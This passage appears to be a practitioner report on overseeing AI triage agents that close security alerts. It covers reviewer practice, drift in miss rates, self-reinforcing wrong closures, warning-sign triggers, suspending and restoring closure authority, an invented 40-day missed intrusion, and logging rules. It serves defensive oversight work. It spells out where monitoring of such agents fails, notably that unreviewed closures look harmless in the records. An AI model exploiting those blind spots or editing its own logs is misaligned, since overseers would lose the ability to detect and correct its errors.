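**Reviewers should write down the reason for each verdict before seeing the agent's opinion.** They should note which record decided the matter and what remains unchecked. A note such as "students often use tunnels" then stands out as a general assumption with no evidence about the computer in question. The review software should keep the agent's stated doubts even if the analyst disagrees with them. It should also attach the reviewer's name to the verdict, since Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with AI.

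Short review sessions are preferable because quality may drop quickly, though the evidence for this is weak. In the Dropzone study, completeness scores fell by 29% between the first and second alerts in the manual group, and by 16% in the group with AI help. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes this to fatigue, but the second alert may have been harder to investigate fully. No study here compares session lengths.

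A one-hour review session, or about six alerts at ten minutes each, is a cautious starting point. The SOC can then compare the share of planted attacks that reviewers catch in the first and second halves of their sessions. With 12 planted attacks a week, it would have about 72 results for each half after 12 weeks, enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. If there is no clear fall, it can try longer sessions.

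A SOC should choose reviewers for each type of alert by how many planted attacks they catch, regardless of seniority. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought that less experienced analysts were more likely to trust AI. In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, perhaps because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their daily work.

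## Withdrawing closure authority and looking back after a miss

A triage agent that passed its tests may miss far more attacks months later without the SOC noticing. Analysts investigate the alerts the agent escalates and learn whether it was right, but the alerts it closes usually get no label except the agent's own verdict. Past closures therefore all look harmless in the records, even if some of the alerts came from attacks.

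Suppose a SOC gets 4,500 alerts a day and 1 in 10,000 comes from an attack, which is 13 or 14 a month. If the agent's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, the number of attack alerts reaching analysts falls from about twelve a month to eight. Even at the old miss rate, analysts would see eight or fewer by chance in about one month in seven. The queue also gets shorter, which managers may take as an improvement.

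This can happen even if the agent doesn't change. An agent may run on the same model as last year while the company has moved to a new sign-in system and intruders have changed their methods. Thurner and colleagues asked SOC staff about "model drift", using a definition that included a model becoming misaligned with changing security conditions.

*AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the vendor Secure.com claims AI detection tools lose 45 to 50% of their tested accuracy in live use, but does not explain how this was measured. A SOC would probably notice a fall that large in overall accuracy within days, because nearly all alerts are harmless and the wrongly escalated ones would flood the queue. It could easily overlook an equally large fall in the share of attacks the tools recognise.

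### How one wrong closure can lead to others

Past closures can also influence new ones. In the set-up Elastic describes for its own SOC, an agent called the Pattern Finder reads cases closed in the past 30 days that came from the same detection rule as the new alert. It reports what percentage were harmless, whether the activity is rare or common, and which earlier cases involved exactly the same activity. A second agent receives this report, runs its own searches, gives a verdict and notes whether the alert fits the pattern.

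The advantage is that an analyst's correction can affect the next alert without anyone retraining the model. In Elastic's example, the Pattern Finder found that earlier verdicts on a rule had been too severe. But analysts are more likely to correct a needless escalation, which gives them work, than a wrong benign verdict, which saves them work. Over time, the case history may therefore push the agent towards closing alerts.

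Analysts still close every case in this set-up, and Elastic doesn't report that an error has repeated itself, but one could. For example, on day 1 the agent might wrongly judge a remote administration tool on a server to be harmless, and a hurried analyst might accept the verdict with one click. When the tool starts again on day 20, the Pattern Finder links to the first case and, as instructed, treats its closure reason as the truth, so an analyst closes the second case as harmless too. The first case leaves the 30-day window on day 31, but the second stays until day 50, so the error can last indefinitely if the activity recurs at least once a month. If the agent could close cases itself, its own verdict would be treated as the truth for the next alert.

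A SOC can weaken this loop by recording how each closure was checked. The agent should treat a past closure as established only if an analyst reached the verdict independently, and the rest should be labelled "unreviewed". The agent then has fewer confirmed examples of harmless activity, so it may escalate more alerts needlessly. Training a model on past closures is riskier than showing them to the agent. An engineer can correct a wrong label in a case history in a minute, but a model trained on that label may have to be retrained or replaced with an earlier version.

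### Warning signs

Ordinary software can check for changes in how the agent works. The triggers below are examples, and a SOC should test them on several months of its own records before relying on them.

| Sign | Example trigger | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure rate by rule | For a rule with 100 alerts a week, the rate rises from 90% to at least 96% for two weeks running | The agent is treating the alerts differently, or the rule is matching different activity | Whether the extra closures are right |
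| Confidence distribution | The share of scores above the closure threshold moves by 10 percentage points in a week, or more than half of all scores are identical | A changed model or prompt, or a score that no longer separates alerts | Overconfidence that was there from the start, or a rise in the base rate |
| Failed or empty searches | Their share doubles in a day for any log source | A broken connection, missing records or badly chosen search terms | A partial gap in the logs when searches still return something |
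| Overrides | An analyst overturns one benign verdict and confirms an attack, or the monthly override rate halves | A definite miss in the first case, and either a better agent or less careful analysts in the second | Mistakes in closures that nobody reviews |
| Time per verdict | The median falls by a third in a day | Skipped searches or an unannounced change of model | Whether the shorter investigations are worse |
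| Changes of model, prompt, log source or detection rule | Any change | Which test results may no longer apply | Changes that the provider does not announce, or new methods of attack |

The closure-rate trigger requires two consecutive weeks because rates vary by chance. If a SOC has 200 rules like the one in the table, nearly five of them would reach 96% in an average week with no change in the agent. Requiring a second week cuts false triggers to about six a year. A rule that fires only a few times a week needs a longer period.

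The SOC has to track versions to notice changes in the agent. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, recommend tracking versions of model configurations, prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules. The document is a preliminary draft from NIST, the US standards institute.

Most of these signs mainly reflect how the agent handles harmless alerts. If one of a rule's 100 weekly alerts comes from an attack and the agent starts closing it, the closure rate rises only from 90% to 91%. Planted attacks reveal such a change much sooner. If the team plants five a week, an agent that misses 5% of them will miss two or more in about 2% of weeks. An agent that misses 40% will do so in about 66% of weeks. Two missed tests in one week are therefore a good reason to suspend automatic closure.

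### Withdrawing authority

Any analyst on shift should be able to suspend automatic closure immediately, without a manager's approval. A needless suspension adds some hours of review, but waiting until Monday could give an intruder the whole weekend to operate. Monitoring software can also suspend closure when a set condition is met. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and advises against letting agents change their own privileges. Restoring closure authority should require two people, one of whom is not judged on the length of the alert queue.

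The suspension should cover every alert type that the fault could affect. A problem with one detection rule may affect only that rule's alerts. If a sign-in log is incomplete, the agent should stop closing any alert that depends on that log. If its model or prompt has been changed without testing, it should stop closing alerts altogether.

In most cases the SOC needs to remove only the agent's ability to close alerts. The agent can keep investigating and writing notes, as in shadow mode. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A SOC should use the shutdown if an attacker may be controlling the agent, because the agent's notes and searches would then be unsafe too.

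Suspending automatic closure will quickly refill the queue. Suppose the agent has been closing 4,200 of 4,500 daily alerts, and the SOC stops it from closing sign-in alerts, which make up 800 of those closures. Analysts now receive 1,100 alerts a day instead of 300 but can review only 340, so the backlog exceeds 5,000 after a week. Even if the agent's notes cut each review to four minutes, 250 alerts a day would still go unreviewed.

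If an update caused the problem, the quickest remedy is to return to the previous version. Megas and colleagues recommend automatic failover to trusted model versions, but note that an older model may share the newly discovered weakness. If it does, analysts should review the riskiest alerts first and leave the rest visibly open. Moving the SOC's 40 weekly audit hours to the queue would add only about 86 four-minute reviews a day, and would stop the tests the SOC needs before it can restore closure authority.

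A SOC should rehearse withdrawing closure authority before it needs to. In separate guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to test how their defences, including fallback arrangements, continue to work when AI tools fail. Suspending automated closure of one alert type for a day each quarter would show whether the off switch works and how quickly the backlog grows.

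Before the repaired agent is allowed to close alerts again, it should handle the missed alert correctly and then catch new planted attacks. Planting 20 different attacks at five a week takes four weeks. If the agent catches them all, the SOC can be 95% confident that the agent's miss rate on such attacks is below about 14%. That may be enough to let the agent close alerts where a miss would do little harm. Authority to close more serious types should wait for further tests.

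### A miss discovered after 40 days

In this invented example, a bank tells a company on 21 April about a fraudulent payment. Analysts trace it to an intruder who started a remote administration tool on a finance server on 12 March. The agent closed the resulting alert the same day because it found a maintenance ticket for the server. The ticket had expired in January, but an engineer had changed the ticket look-up on 1 March so that it no longer checked dates.

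The SOC first saves the alert, the agent's searches and their results, the past cases the agent read, and the versions of its model, instructions and look-up. It also stops any scheduled deletion of related logs. Analysts should do both before correcting the label or rerunning the agent, because a rerun in April may find records that were missing in March. The SOC also suspends every closure that relies on a maintenance ticket.

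The agent has closed about 218,000 alerts since 1 March, and reviewing them all would take more than 36,000 hours. The SOC instead looks for closures with the same reasoning, accounts, machines or detection rule as the mistaken one. Software finds 1,900 closures since 1 March that cited a maintenance ticket, compares the dates, and rules out the look-up fault in all but 90. The search for anything the intruder used covers all stored records. The table lists each closure only in the first group it fits and counts repeats of the same alert once.

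| Why the SOC considers the closure | Closures | Reviewed | From the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relied on an expired ticket | 90 | 90 | 3 |
| It concerned the server or an account the intruder used | 130 | 130 | 4 |
| It cited one of those seven closures as a precedent | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| It came from the same detection rule | 580 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 812 | 292 | 8 |

The SOC reopens all 232 closures in the first three groups and attaches them to the case. It reviews a random sample of the last group to look for unknown faults. The 292 reviews take about 49 hours. Searching for precedents is worthwhile because it finds one attack alert, on an account that nobody had connected with the intruder. This search is possible only if the agent records which past cases it used, as Elastic's Pattern Finder does by linking to matching cases.

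The earliest of the eight alerts is a foreign sign-in from 9 March, so the intruder had access for at least 43 days. Investigators need to establish what he could reach in that time, including from the newly found account. The agent closed all eight alerts, which makes this a lost case. The SOC cannot rule out others. Even if it sampled 60 of the 580 closures from the same rule and found no attacks, that result would be consistent with up to about 29 attack alerts among the 580.

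To correct the causes, engineers restore the date check in the look-up software, where the model cannot skip it. But expired tickets account for only three of the eight wrong closures. The agent closed the sign-in alert because it assumed the employee was travelling, so the SOC also needs to require proof of travel. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide to agents recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding root causes across a whole system. Here that would include asking why nobody tested the look-up after changing it.

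The SOC relabels the eight alerts as attacks so that they no longer count as examples of harmless activity. The other 87 closures that relied on expired tickets also need new reasons, even though the alerts were harmless. Engineers then replay the eight alerts with the saved logs. They also plant new attacks that involve an expired ticket, a ticket for another server, or a ticket written from an account the tester controls.

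Rolling the agent back to an earlier version would not have reopened any of these alerts. The Australian government's standard for its own agencies, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for ways to halt an agent and restore the last known safe state. For a triage agent, restoring that state has to include reopening the alerts it closed while it was faulty.

### What to log

The search in this example depends on records that the SOC made when each alert closed. For every closure, it should keep:

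- the alert and the records the agent retrieved, as they were at the time
- the completed closure checklist, with the time of each search
- any past cases or saved corrections that the agent read
- the versions of the model, instructions, closure threshold, detection rule and fixed limits
- the verdict, the confidence score and the evidence cited
- the person who authorised automatic closure for that alert type, and any later change to the alert's status

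The agent should not be able to edit these logs. The logs should record the evidence it cited in a separate field, because a free-text search for "maintenance ticket" would miss a closure that the agent explained as "planned work". The agent's written explanation helps analysts search but does not prove how the model reached its verdict.

### Official guidance and human responsibility

Official guidance supports most of these precautions but leaves the central question open.

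Six agencies, including the US agency CISA, the NCSC and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The guide also recommends that agents stop and escalate when uncertain, and that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors.

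NCSC-NZ's separate guidance, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, covers security operations more directly. It is credited to the British, Canadian, New Zealand and Australian cyber security centres. It accepts automated triage, but keeps accountability with the human defender and limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also advises human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read strictly, that phrase could cover every closure, because closing an alert changes its status.

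Neither guide says whether an agent may close an alert that nobody has seen, sets trigger values or describes how to search old closures after a miss. The reversibility test is also harder to apply than it looks, because reopening an alert takes one click but does not undo the 40 days an intruder has gained. A SOC should therefore treat a closure as reversible only if it is likely to discover a mistake in time.

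The NIST draft recommends logging the request, the response and whether the response complied with policy. When AI scans logs for unusual events, Megas and colleagues advise having people confirm its findings. That would catch false alarms, but people who check only the AI's findings will not see the events it dismissed.

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In May the NCSC had already warned that an agent is not ready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to the magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

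An analyst on shift cannot reasonably be held responsible for alerts that the SOC's settings closed without showing them to the analyst. Responsibility should rest with a named manager who authorised automatic closure for that alert type and receives its test results. Outsourcing the service is unlikely to remove that responsibility. The Australian Information Commissioner's allegations about the early alerts at Medibank also covered Medibank's service provider, but the Commissioner brought the case against Medibank.
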